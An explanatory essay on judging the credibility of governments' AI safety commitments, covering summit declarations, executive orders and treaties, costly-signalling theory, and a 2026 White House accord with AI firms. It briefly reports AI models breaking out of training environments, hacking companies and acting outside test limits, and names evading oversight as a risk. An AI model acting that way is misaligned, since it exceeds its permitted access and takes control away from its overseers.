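# How to judge whether a government's AI safety commitments are credible

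## What a government promises when it promises AI safety

An AI safety commitment is a government's public statement that it will take, or refrain from taking, some action that affects the safety of artificial intelligence. For example, a government may promise to test new models before companies release them, or to tell a rival government about serious accidents. A commitment is credible when the government will probably keep it, judging by what outsiders can observe of its aims, abilities and constraints.

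Most of these commitments concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Officials worry that people might use these models to do harm, for example by designing a biological weapon. They also worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Loss of control was largely hypothetical when governments first took it up together in 2023, but it is less so now. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as Dylan Welch recounts in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Welch also mentions cases that year in which models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests.

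The main declarations by states begin at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group without China backed new safety institutes (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Later that year, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). In Paris in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign (CSIS, a Washington research institute, *France's AI Action Summit*). In New Delhi in February 2026, 90 countries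 endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026, item 7). In November, the US Treasury Secretary described a further understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

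### How far each kind of commitment binds

Everything on that list is a joint declaration or something looser, and joint declarations bind governments to very little. At Bletchley, governments used the verbs "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". On frontier AI, they resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and they recognised that national approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". They appointed nobody to check compliance, and the only date they set was 2024, when they hoped to meet again. It would have been hard to show that a government had broken its word, even if it had done almost nothing. Governments can join such texts easily because they commit to so little. New Zealand signed up to Bletchley nearly a year late, and the New Delhi list grew from the 86 countries reported in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but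 offers no binding steps* (2026) to the 90 listed by the ministry.

Some declarations are more specific than others. The ministers who met in Seoul planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe, and they wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit nine months later. They called this an "ambition", which is weaker than a duty, but an outsider could check in February 2025 whether the proposals existed.

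When a government brokers a voluntary pledge with companies, the companies make most of the promises. On the second day at Bletchley, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on tests. In Seoul the leaders "noted" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges from AI developers. If a company later drops such a pledge, it is not obvious that any government has broken its word, even though governments took some of the credit for the pledge.

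An executive order is an instruction from a president or prime minister to the government's own agencies. Officials have to obey it, but it affects private companies only through powers the agencies already have by law. A successor can cancel it with a signature, as President Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's order on AI.

Statutes are harder to undo because a legislature has to repeal them. While they are in force, courts can enforce them against companies and often against the government. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the largest example, and regulators can fine companies that break it. The United States has no equivalent. Welch notes the lack of formal AI legislation there, though some American states have passed their own laws.

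A treaty creates obligations under international law, but only between the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe opened one on AI for signature in 2024. Treaties usually let members withdraw after giving notice, and seldom come with a court that can compel a powerful member to comply. A domestic statute matters more to a company, because its regulator can act on it. But a foreign government will often prefer a treaty, because it has no standing to complain when another country repeals its own law.

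Whether a commitment is voluntary or legally binding is at best a rough guide to behaviour. The Trump administration's review of new models before release is nominally voluntary, but Welch calls it strident. A government that licenses exports and buys a great deal of software can make refusal expensive without passing any law, while a statute may change nothing if there are no inspectors to enforce it.

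### Four questions inside "is it serious?"

People who ask whether a government is serious about AI safety are usually asking four questions at once, and each needs different evidence.

Sincerity is whether a government intends to keep a promise when it makes it. This is what most people mean by seriousness, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. A government may not have a single intention, because an administration contains many people who want different things, and one ministry may sincerely support a promise that another finds inconvenient. For example, Trump has rejected calls to slow frontier development and written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while officials under him run the review of new models.

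A government has capacity if it has the staff, money, law and information to do what it promised. A state can sincerely promise to test every frontier model but employ nobody able to run the tests, or have no right to demand the model from the company. The ministers in Seoul acknowledged their "different domestic capacities" in the opening lines of their statement.

A commitment is durable if it holds when leaders or interests change. The United States joined the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden. Three weeks into Trump's second term it declined to sign the one in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned of "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported. The commitment seems to have lapsed with the government that made it. Britain's refusal on the same day is harder to interpret, because a British spokesperson complained that the Paris text lacked "practical clarity on global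 governance", meaning that it promised too little. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence until one knows the reason for it. Britain's web page for the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) now carries a notice that the document dates from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. This is a routine archive label rather than a repudiation, but it leaves unclear whether the present government considers itself bound.

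The fourth question, meaning, is whether the government and the listener mean the same thing by "safety". It gets the least attention, and differences in meaning probably cause a good share of the disappointment. The Bletchley signatories put bias, privacy and data protection in the same document as "issues of control". The ministers in Seoul were more specific about severe risks, naming models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The New Delhi text contains neither "safe" nor "safety". It refers instead to "potential security aspects" and to voluntary measures led by industry. A government could carry out everything it endorsed in New Delhi without reassuring a person who fears loss of control. A statement's scope matters too. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the Paris statement's opening note, which limits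 the statement to civil uses of AI. The statement therefore promises nothing about military systems.

The United States and China can mean different things by AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a Chinese official who uses it may be referring to a model that escapes control, a cyberattack or a threat to political order. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the two governments' May 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, where the Americans sent a team of technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The problem is not limited to AI. In May 2026 the two countries agreed to seek "strategic stability", but CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* explains that they define the phrase differently.

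An invented case shows how much the four answers can differ. Suppose Ruritania promises to let no company release a frontier model until state testers have found it safe. The minister means it, but the testing office has three employees, the opposition is certain to win next month's election and has vowed to drop the policy, and Ruritanian law defines "safe" as free of insults to the head of state. The promise is sincere but fails on the other three counts. In a second version, the definition and the coming election are the same, but the office has two hundred good engineers with full access to every model, and the minister made the promise to get through a summit and plans to exempt the country's biggest company. Ruritania now has the capacity but lacks the will. In a third version, the definition is still the same, but the promise is in the constitution, and every party is happy to leave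 it there because nobody has ever hired a tester or intends to. The promise will last for decades and do nothing. In the last version, "safe" means what a worried foreign scientist would want it to mean, but the promise is still worthless because the minister is lying, the office is empty and the opposition is ready to scrap the policy.

A promise can fail at any of these points, so moderate confidence in each condition means much lower confidence that all four hold. If a listener gives each condition an 80% chance of holding, provided that the others hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The chance that the government delivers is probably somewhat higher, because sincerity is the one condition that is sometimes unnecessary. A court, a legislature or an ally may hold a government to a promise it never meant to keep.

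### Who needs the answer, and what mistakes cost

A listener can mistakenly trust a false promise or dismiss a true one. The harm from each mistake depends on how the listener uses that judgment.

Judging a promise is hardest for a rival state deciding whether to restrain itself. If it slows its own AI programme because it believes a promise the other side then breaks, it may fall behind in a technology both regard as decisive. If it instead doubts a promise the other side would have kept, both keep racing when they would have preferred to slow down, and each takes the other's haste as proof that its suspicion was justified. Welch argues for guarding against this second mistake even when the record is poor. Welch says that past AI talks between Washington and Beijing have produced little except frustration, but that the two governments will need working channels once the risks become harder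 to ignore.

A legislator has to decide whether an executive's promise makes a law unnecessary. Too much trust leaves a gap that the legislator may discover only after an accident, while too little produces a law that duplicates work already under way, which an amendment can usually fix. For companies, the promise is often to enforce rules. If a company believes the promise, it will spend money on compliance, and it will be at a disadvantage to competitors that spent nothing if enforcement never comes. A company that dismisses the promise may face fines or a blocked release. Citizens mostly decide how hard to press the government and whom to vote for. If they believe empty promises, the government is under less pressure to act, but if they dismiss every promise, it has less reason to make any because it gets no credit for keeping them.

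A little arithmetic shows why these people can read the same evidence and reasonably disagree. Let *p* be the probability that the government keeps its promise in the sense that the listener cares about. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false promise and *T* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting on the promise has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pT*, which rearranges to

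*p* > *F* / (*F* + *T*).

A state that expects to lose nine times as much from betrayal as from a missed agreement needs to be more than 90% sure that the promise will be kept. If the two losses are equal, anything above 50% is enough. The formula also suggests that the rival state can rely on weaker evidence if it acts on the promise in small steps. Restraining itself a little at first and waiting to see what happens lowers *F*, because it has less to lose from betrayal.

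Outsiders can improve their estimate of *p* in several ways. They can ask whether the promise is cheap talk, a statement the government could make just as easily without meaning it, or a costly signal, an act that an insincere government would be less likely to take and that therefore carries more information. They can break the official text into separate claims and see which of them anyone could check. In an implementation audit, they go through the government's own orders and laws requirement by requirement, and some researchers turn the result into a compliance score. The enforcement record shows which inspections, refusals, orders and penalties followed from a rule. Deployment behaviour, meaning the AI that a government itself builds, buys and uses and the safeguards it puts around it, shows whether officials accept limits on their own systems. Outsiders can also see whether the commitment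 lasts when the leader changes, or when what the country stands to gain changes. The convictions of a country's scientists are weaker evidence, since the scientists may have no say in policy. All of these methods rely on what outsiders can see, so a government can defeat them by hiding a violation unless it has agreed to verification, in which another party uses agreed access or technical means to check that it is keeping its word.

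## Why some promises carry information and others do not

A government can sign a communiqué promising to test frontier models whether or not it intends to test them. To tell whether it is sincere, an observer has to find something that a sincere government would do and an insincere one would avoid. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s. Much of their work on states concerns military crises, in which each side wants to know whether the other's threats are real.

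In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it happen, because only the other driver can still swerve.

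*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the idea to how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government can make such a promise believable by revealing what it already wants, or by changing its own situation so that breaking the promise becomes unattractive or impossible. The driver in Schelling's game has done the second, because without a steering wheel he cannot swerve even if he loses his nerve.

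### When talk alone is informative

Cheap talk can carry information if the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender makes a statement, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In this model, the sender divides the possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. The receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

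Suppose an ally is deciding how much to rely on Ruritania's testing office. The office's quality is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100, and only Ruritania knows the score. The ally wants its reliance to match the score. Ruritania wants the ally's reliance to be ten points higher, which would be flattering without risking serious embarrassment. If the ally believed the exact scores Ruritania reported, Ruritania would add ten to each one, and the ally would learn to subtract ten.

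But Ruritania can truthfully say "weak" or "strong" if both sides understand the dividing line to be 30. The ally then sets its reliance at 15 or 65, the middle of each band. If the true figure is 30, Ruritania wants the ally's reliance to be 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 when the true figure is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it never gains by lying. If Ruritania wanted 25 extra points instead of ten, no dividing line would work, and the ally would learn nothing from anything Ruritania said.

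The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could be useful even though a government gives up nothing by sending messages on it, because a government that warns of an escaped model usually wants the other side to act on the warning. A promise to slow down is less informative, because each rival wants the other to slow down and so has a reason to make the promise whether or not it means to keep it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes a similar point about companies. A developer's statement of ethical commitment signals nothing unless the developers that make such statements behave better.

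Patell and Guest give diplomacy a little more credit. They think rivals can learn something when American officials consistently stress the same goals, although private assurances alone are weak evidence when so much is at stake.

### What a costly act has to do

Suppose that being believed is worth *B* to a government, and that a certain act would cost a sincere government *c*<sub>s</sub> and an insincere one *c*<sub>i</sub>. The act separates the two if

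*c*<sub>s</sub> < *B* < *c*<sub>i</sub>.

An act is evidence of sincerity when the benefit of being believed exceeds what a sincere government loses by it, but not what an insincere one would lose. Suppose a law restrains companies the government favours. A sincere government planned to restrain them anyway, so it might lose only 4 units by passing the law. An insincere government planned to let them race ahead, so it loses 15. If being believed is worth 10, only the sincere government passes the law. If being believed is worth 20, both do, and the law no longer distinguishes them. An act can therefore involve a large loss and still be uninformative, and a signal that works may stop working when the benefit of being believed grows.

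Real governments are less predictable than this, so a listener has to think in probabilities. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of sincerity after the act = odds before × (chance that a sincere government would act ÷ chance that an insincere one would).

These figures are invented, because nobody knows how often insincere governments sign communiqués. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is sincere, and that 95% of sincere governments and 90% of insincere ones would sign a particular text. The ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so a signature raises the listener's estimate from 50% to about 51%. If the government instead passes the law binding its favoured companies, which 40% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would do, the ratio is 4 and the estimate rises from 50% to 80%.

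Inaction can be evidence too. On the same figures, 5% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would refuse to sign the communiqué, so a refusal should lower the listener's estimate that the government is sincere to 33%. A refusal is a much stronger signal than a signature, although in practice governments that refuse often do so for reasons unrelated to sincerity. If the government does not pass the law, the estimate should fall only to 40%, because most sincere governments would not have passed it either.

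The result also depends on the initial belief, so a listener who began at 10% would reach only 31% after the law. All these figures cover only whether the government is sincere, not whether it can keep the promise or whether the promise will last.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between leaders who tie their hands and leaders who sink costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face only if they later back down, usually through a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. Leaders sink costs by spending money upfront, for example to mobilise troops, that they can't recover whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

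Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these two kinds differ in when the leader bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the leader does later. Those two differences allow four combinations, so Quek added the two that were missing. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI.

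| Kind | When the government pays | Whether the cost depends on keeping the promise | CSET's AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Testbeds and other test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
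| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: it recovers some of the cost by keeping the promise | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

Quek's own examples are military. A country that builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country cannot recover the construction cost, and it pays for the upkeep in instalments. A country that builds bomb shelters before a war it has threatened pays at once, but the shelters offset part of their cost if it carries out the threat, because fewer of its people die.

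Most real acts combine several kinds of signal. A state testing institute needs money for a building at the start and for salaries every year, and closing it would embarrass the minister who opened it. Such combinations also allow more deceit than Fearon's model suggests. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled mobilisation as an act that costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war, and found that a leader can sometimes gain by bluffing.

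CSET defines a costly signal as one where the sender will lose something if it fails to follow through. That definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which a government incurs whether or not it keeps its promise. For example, an expensive AI test facility may show that a government cares about testing, but it gives the government little reason to act on a bad result. A penalty for ignoring the result would give it a reason to act.

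Patell and Guest explain how sunk costs can fail completely. Suppose a country's rivals are considering a preventive war because they fear that AI will soon let it dominate them. A peaceful country and an aggressive one would both want to reassure these rivals, but the aggressive one gains more from being believed, because that gives it time to become dominant. In the notation above, *B* is larger for the insincere government. An aggressive country would therefore pay any sum that a peaceful one would, so rivals can't tell them apart by what they pay, whether all at once or in instalments.

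A reducible cost may be the most promising of the four here. For example, a country could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the country than domination, and governments have little experience of such arrangements. Patell and Guest also consider removing the option to dominate, such as by building AI systems that would refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and rivals would struggle to confirm that the country had no other system that would help.

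This is the hardest case. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether AI could bring such dominance at all. Most AI safety promises are easier to signal. A government that secretly skips some tests gains its companies a few months rather than world dominance, and an ordinary law or budget can plausibly outweigh that gain.

Experiments suggest that people respond to costly signals. Quek found that all four kinds improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon put similar questions to members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how they judged a leader's resolve. However, these studies measure whether a signal persuades people, not whether it is sincere, and an insincere government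 also wants to persuade people.

### Acts with other motives, and acts that listeners misread

A government may have other reasons to adopt an expensive policy that looks like a safety measure. China's rules on what chatbots may say cost Chinese companies money, but they also help the state control political speech. Public money for a testing laboratory also creates jobs and contracts for domestic firms. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival costs the exporter's chipmakers revenue, but a government with no interest in safety might impose it just to stay ahead.

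Such motives make insincere governments more likely to act, so the act is weaker evidence of sincerity. If the invented law also handicapped a foreign competitor, perhaps 50% of sincere governments would pass it, but so would 35% of insincere ones. The ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.4, and a listener who started at even odds would end up 59% confident that the government was sincere, instead of 80%. The best evidence is often in the details that the other motive cannot explain. For example, a rule that binds foreign companies but exempts national champions is probably protectionist, while protectionism is a poor explanation for a rule that binds those champions first.

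CSET warns that governments also send some signals unintentionally and underestimate the downsides of others. For example, American statements about "democratic AI" are meant to show a commitment to civil liberties and privacy, but they may alienate partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Companies may weigh the downsides of an act differently from governments, and officials can misread a signal when they lack the technical context. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends rehearsing signals in exercises with allies and competitors.

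People can credit a government with a commitment it never made. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes how Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders cite a nonexistent American military rule that a human must be "in the loop" when an autonomous weapon is used. The directive they have in mind, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, sets a looser standard. It calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A foreign government that planned around the supposed rule might later accuse the United States of breaking a promise.

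### Whether leaders pay for broken promises

A public commitment constrains a leader only if somebody will punish the leader for breaking it. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon called this punishment "audience costs". In his model, a leader who backs down is punished more the longer a public confrontation has lasted, so the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to retreat. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. If that is right, and if it extends to AI, a British promise should be more credible than a Chinese promise in the same words.

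Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises after 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders seldom committed themselves firmly, preferring threats with loopholes, such as the Eisenhower administration's doctrine of answering aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders could also cite new facts to justify backing down, as the Reagan administration did when it backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviets were not sending MiG fighters there.

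Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear punishment avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so the strongest audience costs never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this, but they note that leaders do sometimes abandon threats and that historians can see what followed. Defenders also cite survey experiments in which people disapprove of imaginary leaders who back down. Snyder and Borghard doubt that these results apply to real politics, because a survey draws respondents' attention to the broken threat and news coverage may not.

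This evidence applies even less directly to AI promises, because Snyder and Borghard studied only threats, and a promise of restraint may work differently. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which found that audience costs can make assurances credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Chaudoin reports an experiment on trade agreements and points out that audiences have strong views about policies regardless of what their leaders promised. Most AI declarations also contain loopholes, such as the words "as appropriate" in the Bletchley text.

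A public AI promise probably constrains a leader much less than Fearon's model implies, unless people at home already wanted the policy. Legislators who campaigned for model testing, or companies that have spent money to comply with it, have their own reasons to object if the government stops. Outsiders can look for such groups, which are better evidence that the promise will be kept than a solemn announcement is.

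Autocrats who answer to domestic elites may also be able to tie their hands, an idea Snyder and Borghard cite from the political scientist Jessica Weeks. This requires that insiders can organise against the leader without his police stopping them, that they think breaking a promise is worse than never making it, and that foreigners can see the leader is vulnerable. The Soviet leadership met the first condition in 1964, when senior officials removed Nikita Khrushchev and nearly all of them kept their jobs. A dictator who controls the security services and appoints his own relatives is much safer. Foreigners can't easily tell whether anyone in Beijing could or would punish Xi Jinping for dropping an AI commitment, so audience costs do little to make a Chinese promise credible abroad.

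Knowing whether a government is democratic or autocratic is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust its promises. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, a statistical study of disputes between states, found that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and old rivalries also affect the size of audience costs. A free press seems especially relevant to AI, because voters can hardly punish a government for skipping tests if nobody reports it.

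### Repeated declarations without enforcement

With the invented figures above, ten communiqués would raise a listener's confidence from 50% to about 63% if each were independent evidence. But a government that has signed nine will usually sign the tenth for the same reasons, so the communiqués are far from independent and the later ones add almost no information.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that repeated declarations weaken the ones that follow. He compares them to money that a central bank prints faster than the economy grows. Unlike the boy in Aesop's fable, governments are warning of a danger that Floridi thinks is real. But listeners stop responding because governments keep calling the problem urgent without enforcing what they have agreed. Informed listeners become sceptical, while members of the public who see only the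 summits may assume that somebody is in charge, which reduces the pressure for a law.

Floridi does not object to all soft law, meaning norms that are not legally binding. Some of it prepares the way for binding rules, as decades of non-binding data protection principles did for the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. He calls this kind iterative, and the kind that replaces enforcement substitutive. To tell them apart, he asks whether a text has a review mechanism or an expiry date, prepares for a binding instrument on a stated timetable, gives specific duties to identifiable actors, and requires monitoring or reporting. A text with none of these features is almost certainly substitutive. Floridi classes the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts as substitutive. The ministers in Seoul did set a target date for proposals on risk thresholds, but did not say that the proposals would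 become law.

The evidence that repeated declarations carry less weight is mostly by analogy. Floridi draws on research showing that people pay less attention to warnings after several false alarms, and on the technology industry's codes of conduct between 2004 and 2019, which he says changed little until the European Union legislated. Nobody seems to have measured whether the New Delhi declaration carried less weight because of the three before it. Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. Three years after Bletchley, it is too early to rule that out, since the principles behind the GDPR took decades to become law.

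His argument is most convincing about missed follow-up. Another signature is only weak evidence, but if a government promised at one summit to produce something by the next and then arrives with a new declaration instead, the new promise deserves less credit, even if it is better worded.

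## Turning an official statement into claims that can be checked

Official statements mix promises with hopes, compliments and descriptions of what a government already does. To check whether a government kept its word, an outsider has to pick out the promises and rewrite each one so that later events could show whether the government kept it. A quick way to find the promises is to ask how the government could fail to do what each sentence says. "We affirm the importance of safe AI" contains no promise, because there is no way to break it.

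Suppose Ruritania announces that it "will work with developers to ensure that advanced models receive appropriate testing". Asking seven questions shows what the announcement leaves unspecified.

1. Who has to act? "Ruritania" might mean the testing office, a ministry or nobody in particular.
2. What do they have to do? A single phone call would count as working with developers.
3. By when? There is no date, so the government can never be late.
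4. How would anyone measure it? An outsider needs to know which models are "advanced" and what counts as a test.
5. Who checks? If only the ministry sees the results, everybody else has to take its word.
6. What happens if they fail? Ruritania mentions no penalty, either for itself or for a developer that refuses.
7. What are the exceptions? The word "appropriate" could excuse any model that officials would rather not test.

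A checkable version might read: "From 1 March 2027, the testing office will test every model that cost over $100 million to train before its release, and will publish the results within 30 days." Ruritania would still face no penalty for breaking this promise, but a journalist could tell if it missed a deadline. The lack of a penalty makes a promise less credible but no harder to check, whereas a missing date or an undefined measure can make checking impossible.

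The answers have to come from the text itself. Officials often add details at press conferences, and these are worth recording under the speaker's name, but a successor can disown them more easily than a signed document. The original wording is also worth finding, because reports can misquote it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes a pledge that models will not access technical systems "in intended ways", presumably a slip for "unintended" that reverses the promise.

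Sometimes outsiders have no text to read. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and would share the details only with companies that might take part. Because developers could see the details, the secrecy did not serve its usual purpose of stopping them from training their models to pass the test. Everyone else could check only the surrounding facts, such as how many models officials reviewed and whether any company delayed a release.

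### What a document demands and what it merely allows

The seven questions help identify what a promise leaves out. Affordance analysis helps assess what it includes, by sorting a document's provisions according to how strongly they push each reader towards an action. The term comes from psychology, where an object's affordances are the actions it makes possible for a particular person. For example, a football makes a game possible only for someone who finds it, can play and has others willing to join in.

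Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, applied this idea to OpenAI's plan for handling its models' most dangerous capabilities. On their scale, a document can demand or refuse an action, and the reader cannot work around either kind of provision. It can also request, encourage or discourage an action, which leaves the reader some freedom, or simply allow it. They also consider whether a provision can have any effect, which depends on whether the people concerned know about it, can use it, and have the support of law and custom if they do.

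Coggins and colleagues coded the plan separately for OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees safety. The results depended heavily on whose position they considered. For example, one sentence lets the chief executive make decisions without the advisory group. They coded it as allowing the chief executive to skip a risk evaluation, but as a refusal for the group, which cannot block the decision. The board committee can review the chief executive's decisions and the board can reverse them, but they coded both powers as requests because nothing compels the directors to use them.

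They found that the plan requested evaluations, at least in part, in three of 24 categories of AI risk and required them in none. They concluded that the plan did not guarantee any safety practice.

Some of their coding is debatable. They say they found no demands partly because the plan is materially just a PDF file. But a statute is also just text, and its force comes from the courts and officials who apply it. Because OpenAI dropped the category of "Medium" capabilities for severe harm from the plan, they also say the plan encourages the company to release models with those capabilities. "Allows" seems more accurate than "encourages". Two people should therefore code a document independently and compare their results before either draws conclusions.

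The details of an exception also matter. Under the plan, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model, but it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Coggins and colleagues correctly treat this as permission to deploy more dangerous models. But the duty to announce also gives outsiders something to check, unlike the words "as appropriate" in the Bletchley declaration.

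Coggins and colleagues suggest analysing state documents in the same way, including the European Union's AI Act. A state can make real demands because courts enforce its laws, so the reader has to trace each "must" to its legal basis, such as a statute or an agency's existing authority, and will sometimes find none. A state document also affects more people. If a law says a regulator "may" fine a company for skipping tests, the tests are a demand on the company, but the regulator is allowed, not required, to fine it, and a citizen cannot insist on a fine. Waivers and national security exemptions work like the chief executive's override at OpenAI. Most provisions in agreements between states are in practice requests at best, however firm the wording.

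### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a single page of voluntary safety measures, which Trump posted online with a page of signatures. The document is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The clauses below are as reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Alignment" here means how far a model behaves as its developers intend.

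| Clause | What the companies undertake | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | A new break-in by a signatory's model |
| Internal checks | To have a team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Very little, unless the company publishes the findings |
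| External audit | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | The auditor's name, access and report |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | The committee's members and terms of reference |
| Shared standards | To meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices | A published standard |
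| Future law | Nothing, though it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law | A bill, and the administration's position on it |

The clause on hacking is the most demanding because it concerns a result rather than a procedure. A company can monitor its models diligently and still fail to stop one from breaking into somebody else's computers. New incidents can also be compared with earlier ones, since Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But the clause gives companies a reason not to disclose breaches. Outsiders will often learn of a breach only if the company reports it, and nothing in the table requires it to.

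The clause on external audits would be the most valuable if the companies carried it out fully. In a financial audit, the auditor compares a company's accounts with rules that someone else wrote. The six companies promised audits before agreeing on any shared rules, so an auditor could mostly check whether a company's controls worked as the company intended. An outsider can still check whether each of the six companies has named its auditor.

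It is not entirely clear who has to act. The measures apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, while Nvidia mainly sells chips. Microsoft attended the August meeting on model vetting, according to Fortune, but is not among the signatories. Neither Mascellino nor Duball reports a deadline or a penalty. Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding", a phrase that doesn't specify any consequence for companies that fail to comply. He did say that the authorities, including the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, would "nab" people when models are not used for good, but that threat was about misuse and does not necessarily apply to a company that skips its audit.

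In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The case for the accord is stronger because federal legislation looked unlikely. Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse, that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Companies that meet regularly can at least revise their standards faster than Congress can amend a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start rather than the only thing the companies would ever do.

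Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for Brookings, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, goes further and argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Trump cast some doubt on outside scrutiny when he told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", as an external auditor would have to do.

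Wheeler's argument is stronger on the text as signed, because the companies decide what the controls are and what counts as good enough. Londono's view would be more plausible if the companies published a common standard and an auditor then reported that one of them had failed it. Publishing only assurances that everything was working would support Wheeler's view.

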